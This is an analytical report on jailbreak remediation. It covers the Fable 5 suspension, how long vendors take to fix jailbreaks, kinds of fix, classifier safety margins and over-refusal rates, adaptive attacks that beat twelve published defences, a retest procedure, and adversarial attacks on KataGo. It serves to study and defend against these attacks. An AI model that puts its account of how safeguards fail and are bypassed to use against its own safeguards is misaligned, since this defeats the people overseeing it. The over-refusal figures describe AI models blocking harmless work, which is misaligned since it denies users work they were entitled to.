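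Anthropic's public statements don't give the date it first received Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", and they place this between the release and Jassy's calls of June 11. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, an essay by Katie Moussouris, also suggests that Anthropic had the report before the order. Moussouris runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. She writes that Anthropic had sent her the research paper for an opinion and that nobody expected an export control to follow. By the evening of June 12, Anthropic had certainly reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, so it learned of the failure within about three days of the release, and probably within two.

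The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

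### Two readings of the order

Anthropic argued that the finding was narrow and gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It later tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic warned that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

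The government objected to both the model and the company's conduct. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials issued the order "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (quoted in Reuters, *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*). A source familiar with the administration's thinking gave a similar account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but a source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

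Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the finding was, though much of it comes from Anthropic. Moussouris, an independent expert but one Anthropic chose, had read the paper and considered the behaviour it described ordinary defensive work. More than 40 security leaders signed an open letter saying that other leading models had the same issue, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read the paper. On the other side, the order gave no technical details, and Anthropic says officials offered only verbal evidence.

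It is harder to tell who is right about Anthropic's conduct. The two sides disagree even about how much warning the company had. Officials say they talked to Anthropic for hours, while a source familiar with Anthropic says nobody had told the company that the government saw a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the early conversations were about the jailbreak and the threat came up only with the deadline.

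Someone could also defend a pause without believing that the jailbreak was serious. On June 12 nobody had had more than three days to find out how far the technique extended, and the underlying model was more capable than those Anthropic compared it with. A few days offline would have done little harm and would have protected against the chance that the jailbreak was worse than it seemed. But the same reasoning would apply to every new report about every highly capable model. Press accounts said that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no company can currently build.

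The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. A separate concern about access would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass.

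The terms for lifting the controls also covered more than the jailbreak. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the reported technique but hasn't said when it was ready. If the classifier was ready after a week, most of the delay was spent on negotiation.

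### What the lag measures

The same episode can make Anthropic look fast or slow, depending on which two dates one chooses.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Suspension | 3 |
| Anthropic learns of the jailbreak | Suspension | 0–3 |
| Suspension | Return of Fable 5 | 19 |
| Anthropic learns of the jailbreak | Return of Fable 5 | 19–22 |

The first row is the relevant one for misuse, because nobody could use the jailbreak on Fable 5 after the suspension. A customer whose software depended on the model would care more about the 19 days without it. The last row gives the remediation lag, meaning the time until a working fix reached users. It is a little too short for some users, because Anthropic restored the model on its own services on July 1 but said only that it would return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms "as quickly as possible".

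Companies also have some freedom to decide when their response time starts. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity". It also said it was setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which should shorten the time before somebody reads a report. But the promise sets no limit on how long confirmation may take. People disagreed about severity in June, and if the company and the finder argued about it for two weeks, Anthropic could leave the jailbreak working during that time without breaking its promise.

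A vendor could avoid this by publishing four dates for each report: when it arrived, when staff reproduced the failure, when a fix reached all users, and when the fix passed a retest. Readers could then calculate the interval they needed. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards for Fable 5, but it gives no date for either test.

### How ordinary software compares

The Zero Day Initiative passes security researchers' findings on to software vendors and gives them 120 days to fix a vulnerability. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that surveys how AI is changing vulnerability research, sampled 1,417 of the initiative's advisories. In that sample, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

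These medians are all just under the deadline, which suggests that vendors time their fixes to meet it. A vendor that could fix a flaw in a month has little reason to hurry if the finder will wait four months before publishing. Most vendors face no deadline for fixing jailbreaks, so there is no known number that the typical lag should fall near.

The most recent quarter in the sample has the highest median of the series, 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. A 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the ninth-shortest lag to the ninth-longest, a range that includes more than a third of the cases. The quarter is therefore weak evidence that a surge in AI-discovered bugs has slowed vendors down, even though the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026.

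A flaw reported during those six weeks can't have taken 148 days to fix, so the quarter must include cases that ended in it, whenever they were reported. A high median could therefore mean that vendors were clearing old cases, which would be good news. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the time to fix has not shifted noticeably so far, which seems right.

Google fixes reported bugs in Chrome faster. The median time to fix a bug reported by an outsider was 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. For reports that credit an AI system with the discovery, the median was between 16 and 26 days. The preprint doesn't establish why these bugs were fixed sooner. AI-assisted reports might include better evidence or concern bugs that are easier to fix.

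Compared with these figures, the three weeks for Fable 5 look quick and the four months for Microsoft 365 Copilot look normal. But hosted AI systems have a large advantage if the time is measured until users are protected, rather than until a fix is released. When a company fixes a model on its own servers, every user gets the fix at once. Users of ordinary software often have to install it, and Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that a patch for client software can take over six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

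Fixes to AI systems are probably less complete than fixes to ordinary software. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes in ordinary software did not completely remove the vulnerability. Nobody has a comparable figure for jailbreaks, but a rate as low as 7% would be surprising, since all the repairs to KataGo, a Go-playing AI, failed against newly trained attacks.

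### Reports that nobody has fixed yet

The Zero Day Initiative medians count only the flaws that vendors fixed, so ignoring difficult reports forever makes a vendor's median look better.

Suppose a vendor receives ten reports on the same day. It fixes four after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and the other six are still open on day 100. The average time to a fix for the four fixed reports is 25 days, but the median for all ten is more than 100 days, because fewer than half have a fix by then. Both figures are correct, but a vendor would prefer to publish the average because it makes its fixes look faster.

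A sudden rise in reports creates a similar distortion even if the vendor ignores none of them. Most reports are then recent, and the only recent ones with fixes are those fixed quickly. A vendor that opened its first jailbreak programme two months ago can't yet have a report from it that took six months to fix.

The figures below, from Lbath and colleagues, show how large this problem can be. They measure how often reports of ordinary software flaws lead to a fix.

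| Source of the reports | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing built into projects' own work, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| syzbot, automated testing of operating-system kernels, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
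| Anthropic, reports that an outside firm had reviewed | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, reports sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

In the last two rows, Anthropic found the flaws and other people have to fix them. Even if the maintainers had made each of the 165 fixes within a day, 95% of the reports Anthropic sent directly would still be open. Readers could learn almost nothing about what happens to a typical report from the average lag for the fixed cases.

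The rows are not fully comparable. Only OSS-Fuzz and syzbot have a fixed limit of 90 days, while the other programmes count every fix up to some date, and some of Anthropic's reports may be too recent to expect a fix. The targets and report quality also differ. Still, careful reports in modest numbers seem to do far better than bulk reports to volunteers who didn't ask for them. Somebody with 50 variants of one jailbreak would probably get a faster response by sending the vendor a single clear report about what the variants have in common.

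A fair summary takes all the reports received in a given period and gives the share fixed within 30, 90 and 120 days. Reports that are still open then lower this share instead of being left out. The Kaplan–Meier method can also include open reports, but it assumes they are as likely to be fixed later as the others, which is clearly false for reports the vendor has rejected.

### Jailbreaks that stay in circulation

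A jailbreak that spreads on public forums may never be reported to the vendor, who may learn of it at the same time as everyone else. *Do Anything Now* (Shen et al., 2023) studied 1,405 such prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them worked about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

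The 240-day figure measures how long people kept a prompt in circulation, not how long it worked or how long the vendor took to fix it. A prompt may stay on a forum for years after the vendor has blocked it, or it may disappear after a week and still work for anyone who saved a copy. But OpenAI had very likely heard of a prompt that had been public for eight months, so a 95% success rate suggests that repair was slow in 2023.

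FAR.AI's leaderboard suggests that how long a known attack keeps working now depends heavily on the vendor. In mid-2026, mostly public techniques still broke two of the four models but not the other two. The leaderboard didn't record when each technique first became public, so it gives no number to compare with the 240 days.

Anyone with a small budget could estimate how long a typical public jailbreak keeps working on each company's models. They would run the same set of public jailbreaks, with known dates, against each major model every month, record the last month in which each one worked, and apply the Kaplan–Meier method to the results. The testers would have to leave the wording unchanged, since an updated jailbreak is a new attack, and keep the harmful answers private.

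### Why some fixes take longer

The public cases don't show that the most dangerous failures get the fastest fixes. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI, which concerned a chemical weapon, got only an automatic reply. Anthropic fixed the Fable 5 jailbreak within about three weeks, though by its account the jailbreak produced routine defensive work. These are only two cases, and Anthropic also had more people ready because it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch. But a phone call to the treasury secretary and the loss of its best product must also have sped up the fix.

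Publicity can speed up fixes, but not reliably the right ones, because attention goes to findings that journalists and officials happen to hear about. Publicity may also make companies less forthcoming. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Outside testers might also hesitate to report a minor jailbreak if they thought the report could take a model away from everyone who uses it.

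A vendor has to reproduce a failure before fixing it. This is usually easy for a software flaw, because the same input crashes the program every time. A jailbreak is harder to reproduce because it may work on only one attempt in five, and only with a version of a classifier that has since changed. A vague description doesn't help much, so the government's verbal evidence about Fable 5 would have been a poor start if Anthropic hadn't also had Amazon's paper. A finder can save the vendor days by including the full transcript, the model ID, the time of each attempt and the number of failed attempts.

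The side effects of a fix slow down even a vendor that accepts the report. Moussouris argued that the behaviour in Amazon's paper "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for people who defend software. Anthropic did block the technique, but this interrupted harmless coding requests more often. Testing for such side effects before releasing a fix is a good reason for a delay of days or weeks. It is a much weaker reason for leaving a serious jailbreak open for months, because a vendor can block too much at first and loosen the filter later.

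Taking a model offline is the fastest remedy and has the largest side effects. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. Companies that had built it into their own software had to find every place where they called it and switch to another model. That disruption would be easy to justify for a jailbreak that could lead to mass casualties but is much harder to justify for a borderline case, so vendors need to decide in advance what kind of failure warrants a withdrawal.

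Some failures also take longer to fix because they share a cause with many others. Several of the flaws in Rehberger's series, for example, depended on prompt injection. If a vendor blocks one way the agent leaks data but leaves the underlying weakness in place, the reported case counts as fixed, but a similar one can appear the next month. A vendor can therefore fix each reported case quickly while the weakness lasts for years.

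When several companies' models share a weakness, attackers can exploit it until the slowest company fixes it. They can also learn from the first public fix where to look in the other models. Software vendors are familiar with this danger, and it is growing. According to Lbath and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, could turn public patches for browsers into working exploits within hours. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and somebody tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

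### Open weights

Everything so far assumes that the vendor controls the system. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run a copy. The company can release a corrected version, but it can't recall the old one or install a filter on other people's computers. People who want to misuse the model have good reason to keep the copy with the known weakness, and they can run it without a safety classifier or retrain it to stop refusing.

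The remediation lag for an open-weight model therefore needs a different end date, such as the day the company releases a repaired version or the day the main hosting services have switched to it. Both dates are worth recording because most people use a model through a hosting service, and a repair there protects them from attacks like prompt injection. Either date means little for deliberate misuse, because people can keep using old copies that were never repaired.

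Export controls don't solve the problem either, as Moussouris pointed out during the Fable 5 suspension, because the United States can't reach foreign models people have already downloaded. She expected many of them to match Fable and Mythos within months. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview became available to partners. Lbath and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3 developed complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Across twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models tend to match closed models' scores about eight months later.

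If that gap persists, fixing a jailbreak in a closed model keeps the model's most dangerous abilities from attackers for roughly four to eight months, until they can get similar abilities from a model with no safeguards to bypass. A remediation lag of three weeks uses up about a tenth to a sixth of that time, and a lag of four months uses up half to all of it.

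## What a fix changes, and how to test it

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the company dealt with the report, but much weaker evidence that the model became harder to misuse. That also depends on which other techniques still work and whether people who know about the fix can find new ones.

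### Six kinds of fix

| Fix | What the vendor changes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Block known text | A list of words or patterns to reject | Most rewordings |
| Retrain a safety classifier | Which requests or answers the filter stops | Techniques unlike the training examples |
| Retrain the model | How the model itself responds | New techniques, and sometimes new faults |
| Limit tools or permissions | What a fooled model can do | Harmful text, and misuse of the remaining permissions |
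| Restrict access | Who can use the model's riskiest abilities | Misuse by approved users, and stolen accounts |
| Withdraw the model | Whether anyone can use it | Copies outside the vendor's control |

Retraining the model and blocking text make an attack less likely to succeed. Limiting the model's tools reduces the damage when one does succeed, and restricting access reduces the number of people who can try. Vendors usually combine several of these.

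Retraining the model is the slowest of these repairs, because the vendor has to check that everything else still works. It can also improve one behavior while making another worse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training data on biology requests that earlier models had wrongly refused or wrongly helped with. Without its filters, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But it responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe prompts, down from 95.8%.

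A vendor can also change a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a short learned prefix to every input to steer the model towards the behaviour of a safer one. The prefix adds only 0.003% to the parameter count of LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta. The vendor needs a safer model to imitate, so this is mainly a way to bring an existing improvement to users before the next major release. Anyone running their own copy of the model can leave the prefix out.

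Restricting access lets a vendor keep a risky ability available to the people who need it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme loosens safeguards for security workers who have verified their identity. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security to keep using the most capable models, which makes their accounts harder to steal. Anthropic had no equivalent for Fable 5 at first, so it aimed to block penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's own systems) for everyone until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

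### Blocking words or blocking actions

When software acts on a model's output, developers can either filter that output or limit what it can do. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, reviewed 2,888 recorded flaws in open-source AI software and found only 41 that an attacker could exploit solely through the language model's behaviour. They compared these with 75 flaws in similar software, none of which depended on the model's behaviour.

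| Developers' correct patches | Flaws triggered through the model | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines changed | 43 | 14 |
| Mean lines changed | 56.4 | 28.8 |
| Median files changed | 1 | 1 |

The larger patches mostly involved more changes within one file. Ma and colleagues examined the changes by hand and found that all of them concerned the boundary between the model and the rest of the software. The number of changed lines is only a rough guide to effort, and the study doesn't report how many days the patches took. But the difference in size suggests that developers who plan for an ordinary bug fix may underestimate the work.

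One of the 41 flaws was in a program that let a model write database queries. An attacker could get the model to write a query that created files. When Ma and colleagues gave the flaw to an AI repair agent, its fix rejected any query containing certain words, including harmless queries that contained "attach". The program's developers had instead configured the database to refuse the dangerous action. Their repair is better because rewording a query doesn't get around it and harmless queries still run.

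Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agent and model. A repair counted only if it blocked several variants of the attack and left the program's normal functions working. On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the flaws triggered through the model, about 11 percentage points below their rate for the comparison flaws. One agent, SWE-agent, failed in 108 cases. In 48 of these, the program worked normally but the attack still succeeded. In another 25, the agent stopped the attack by breaking something users needed. A tester who checked only the original attack or only the normal functions would have approved many of these bad repairs.

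Limiting actions works best when the harm requires a specific action that can be refused, such as creating a file or sending an email. But when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the text itself is harmful, so the vendor has to judge the meaning of requests and answers. This is why defenses depend so heavily on classifiers.

### The safety margin around Fable 5

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

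- **Prohibited:** uses such as ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- **High-risk dual use:** professional work that looks like an attack, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. The classifiers should block this too.
- **Low-risk dual use:** work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction.
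- **Benign:** everyday work such as debugging. The classifiers should allow it, though they sometimes block it by mistake.

Anthropic calls the blocked requests in the last two groups the safety margin. The company sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier launch.

As a simplified example of the tradeoff, suppose a classifier scores each request by how harmful it looks and blocks those above a threshold. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, which lowers its score by 2.

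| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Disguised harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 30.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 0.5 gives some protection against every disguise of this strength, including those nobody has reported yet, but it blocks about 13 times as many harmless requests. Harmful requests are rare. If they make up one in 10,000, then of every million requests, a classifier with a threshold of 1.0 blocks about 98 harmful ones and about 159,000 harmless ones. Real classifiers should separate the two groups far better, but lowering their thresholds also blocks more harmless requests.

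Unlike moving the threshold, retraining the classifier on a reported jailbreak changes the scores. In the example, it would raise the scores of requests with that disguise back towards 3, but could leave a different disguise as effective as before. It can also affect harmless requests that resemble the reported ones. Anthropic says its new classifier flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

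A blocked request to Fable 5 goes to the less capable Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and users can easily retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. These fallbacks make a large margin easier to tolerate, because a wrongly blocked user can still get a weaker answer. But blocking the technique in Amazon's report may deny an attacker very little, because Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

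Anthropic regards this as a sign that the jailbreak was minor. In its view, the technique reached the safety margin but not the behaviour the classifiers exist to stop. That seems right for most of what Amazon reported. The exploit demonstration is harder to categorise, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk. Anthropic may not have had in mind the kind of demonstration even a small model can write, but outsiders can't check where the boundary lies if the company decides case by case.

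Vendors also shrink the margin again when users complain or the classifiers improve. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that made the biology classifier block far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. Test results from before such an update no longer describe the system people are using, even if the change is a good one.

### What the 99% figure covers

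The new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts that use one reported technique. Anthropic trained it to recognise that technique, so a competent repair should score high. New techniques won't be a random sample from the same population, because an attacker tries many ideas and keeps one that gets through. The techniques people use after a repair are therefore the ones it handles badly. In Go, KataGo's first repair stopped the original attack almost completely, but a retrained attacker still won nearly half its games.

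Even for the reported technique, the risk depends on why the remaining attempts succeed. If the classifier misses a full 1% of attempts at random, someone who tries 69 times has an even chance of getting through at least once. If it always misses the same few requests, repeating a blocked request won't help, but an attacker who finds one that gets through can use it every time. Anthropic doesn't say which is closer to the truth or how many attempts it tested. It does say that the answers that get through may lack the detail a cyberattacker would need.

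According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment covers both versions, so it doesn't show how much the repair helped. Separate results for the old and new classifiers on techniques that Anthropic hadn't trained against would be more informative.

### Repair from a few examples

No vendor can collect thousands of examples of a jailbreak that somebody reported this morning. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, asked how much protection a vendor could get from very few. Their experiment worked as follows:

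1. They took one successful example of each of several jailbreak strategies.
2. A language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of each strategy, aimed at a range of other harmful requests.
3. The researchers used the imitations, along with ordinary chat prompts, to update a defence. They compared five kinds, including a text filter and a retrained classifier that checks requests before the model sees them.
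4. They attacked the updated system with new examples of the same strategies and with variants that the defence had not seen.
5. They measured how often the system refused harmless prompts from real users.

The retrained classifier did best, cutting the success rate of the same strategies by 99.6% and that of the unseen variants by 93.6%, averaged over three language models. These are relative reductions, so a variant that had worked half the time would still work about 3% of the time. The text filter also did well against the strategies it had seen, cutting their success rate by a factor of more than 15, but it lost much more of its effect against the variants than the classifier did. Writing more imitations greatly improved the classifier.

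All five defences refused more harmless prompts than before, though the increase for the retrained classifier was minimal. Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged, and its harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts. They acknowledge that the classifier had partly adapted to that collection. The increase might be larger for other kinds of request, such as the coding work that Fable 5's new classifier interrupts.

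The unseen variants are a fair test of whether a repair covers close relatives of a known attack. But Peng and colleagues designed them in advance, so the tests don't show what an attacker could do after studying the repaired system. The approach also depends on the vendor noticing the jailbreak, because if its monitoring misses one, it has no example to learn from.

Later research has tried to make this kind of repair routine. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) proposes a guard that keeps learning after release. The researchers first tested an existing classifier, LlamaGuard-8B, which blocked 72% of plainly harmful prompts but did much worse on three types of jailbreak absent from its training. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Its staff collect new attack techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers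 and security forums. They describe each one in writing, with at least 30 examples, and a program generates more examples for training.

Sangfor's system also looks for harmful subjects that the classifier wasn't trained on. It flags conversations that are very different from the training data and groups similar ones together. Staff then decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless trend or noise. This could catch problems that nobody has reported, although an attacker can avoid being flagged by making a request look ordinary.

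Training a defence against an attack may not always require examples of that attack. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that adjusts selected parts of the model's internal processing. The defence rejected 96.4% of attacks when its only harmful training examples were plainly harmful requests, and 96.6% when two families of jailbreak were added. The over-refusal rate was about 10% in both cases, which would be a serious drawback if ordinary users ran into it often.

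### Testers who know the defence

The strongest evidence against relying on old attacks comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how a defence works and can change approach in response. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

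| Kind of defence | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two; up to 98% for RPO |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
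| Information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed in every case; 95% |

Standard attacks had succeeded far less often in fixed tests, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't just fooled the automated grader.

An automated attack that used no knowledge of the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used full knowledge of the defence's design succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping a fix secret may therefore slow attackers a little, but a test that relies on that secrecy will overstate how well the fix works.

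Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The participants succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated, despite having limited information about the systems. On a selected subset, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with the best attempts of a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the search. But it is a good reason to include people in a retest.

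The 12 defences were mostly research methods and standalone filters, so we can't infer from the results how often a full set of vendor safeguards would fail. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some tests, access to a filter's confidence scores. They were testing whether the defences could be broken, not how long it would take. A defence that fails this test might still make attacks harder, and the researchers consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

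The results for trained models are probably the most important for someone testing a fix. A vendor that collects jailbreaks and trains against them is using roughly the same method as Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues point out that in earlier work on image recognition, training against attacks helped meaningfully only when the attacks kept adapting during training, and only against the kinds of attack included. OpenAI applies this principle to prompt injection in its work with GPT-Red.

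### Two rounds of fixes at OpenAI

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in long agentic tasks. OpenAI says it then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute gave the same explanation.

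The final safeguards may have worked well. OpenAI also says that they blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns, but it already knew about those attacks. The team that had just broken the system was best placed to confirm the announced fix, but the launch went ahead without the team getting a proper chance to try again.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them, and that it mitigated everything the four private firms found before launch. This is the right order, but OpenAI doesn't explain what a retest involves. Running the reported jailbreak again would show only whether that jailbreak still works.

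UK AISI came closer to an adaptive retest when it tested GPT-5.6 in repeated rounds and found universal jailbreaks in each one. OpenAI's repairs between rounds may have stopped each reported jailbreak, but they did not remove the weakness that let skilled testers find another. Publishing the hours spent in each round would show whether the repairs at least made new jailbreaks harder to find.

### A retest procedure

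A vendor and its testers could check a repair in six steps:

1. **Confirm the version.** Before testing starts, the vendor freezes the repaired system, and both sides check that its model, filters and settings match what users will get. A few prompts with known outcomes might have revealed the fault in the GPT-5.5 test early enough to correct it.
2. **Repeat the reported attack.** Testers run it many times on a range of requests. By the rule of three, 300 independent attempts without a success put the 95% upper limit on its success rate at 1%.
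3. **Try close variants.** The vendor keeps some variants out of the repair's training and uses them only for testing. It can also hold back a whole type of jailbreak, as *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) does by training a classifier on the other types and testing it on the missing one.
4. **Let people adapt.** The original finder and at least one new team learn how the repair works and try anything they like. They need more time than the first discovery took. If that was six hours, it takes 18 hours without a success to rule out, with 95% confidence, that equally skilled testers would still succeed once every six hours on average.
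5. **Measure the cost to ordinary users.** Testers send the same harmless requests to the old and new versions, including some that resemble the attack. With 1,000 requests, a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 4% would usually show up.
6. **Report the results separately.** The vendor publishes the date, the version, the hours spent, and the results for the old attack, the variants, the adaptive attempts and the harmless requests. It repeats the adaptive test whenever it retrains the model or loosens a filter.

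If the adaptive testers succeed, the vendor can still release the repair because it blocks a known attack. But the vendor should describe it as a partial fix and keep the report open.

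## What may still be claimed about a system that people have beaten

A system can fail a retest and still be very good at most of what it does, so a failure usually calls for a narrower claim. "Superhuman" and "robust" are hard to narrow because they leave out the conditions under which they apply. *Survey of Artificial Intelligence for Card Games* (2019) put the best Go and chess programs on the top step of a four-step scale, on which "high-human" means better than most people and "super-human" means better than all of them. That definition leaves out what those people knew about the program, how many games they played, how they prepared, and which version they faced. In 2022, KataGo was better than everyone who played it in the ordinary way, but Kellin Pelrine outplayed it after studying the adversary's games.

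"Robust" has the same problem, and Tseng and colleagues divide it into three properties that somebody can test separately:

- **Human robustness:** an all-knowing observer picks any moment in a game and hands the decision to a person of ordinary skill, who gets no hindsight. If that person would consistently and intentionally do much better than the system, the system fails.
- **Training-compute robustness:** the least computing anyone needs to train an opponent that beats the system at a chosen rate. Researchers can only put an upper limit on it, because somebody may find a cheaper attack.
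- **Inference-compute robustness:** how quickly the system's results against an opponent improve when it gets more computing per move.

None of the defended Go programs was human-robust, because an amateur can make the right defensive move against the attacks on them almost every time. Some did fairly well on the third property against particular adversaries, such as the one that makes KataGo give away two stones.

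### What a win rate leaves out

The usual evidence that a program plays at human level or above is its win rate against strong opponents. Lanctot and colleagues argue that a good player needs both good average results and resistance to an opponent dedicated to beating it.

A win rate against one opponent can be a very misleading measure of overall strength. The ring-building adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. On the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings, that result would put it about 620 points above KataGo, which is much stronger than the best humans, yet the adversary plays ordinary Go at a novice level.

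Even the adversary's 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo, a program it had never trained against, gives the wrong impression of how well it plays Go. In the discussion below the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the adversary's creators pointed out that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated player would rank among the best 250 in the world, but that he himself beats the adversary despite being a weak amateur.

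### Is any Go program superhuman?

The essay, from February 2023, argues that probably none is, because strong human players can beat the strongest programs. But it estimates that Pelrine was about as good at Go as an international master is at chess, so most Go players could not do what he did.

People who want to keep the label point out that KataGo still beats professionals in normal play, which nobody in the dispute denies. David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimated in the same discussion that dangerous large rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. At that rate, someone who played KataGo once a day would see one about every three years. In professional events, a notable case comes up only every few years and makes the Go news. Because these rings are so rare, the blind spot hardly affects KataGo's average performance.

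Opponents can stop playing normally when they learn something better. Gray and colleagues make a related point about Diplomacy, where people may start to copy a very strong program's style and others may then learn to exploit that style, so the program can do well at first and badly later without changing. KataGo's record against professionals is good evidence of how it performs against players who don't know the exploit, but it can't settle how it performs against players who do.

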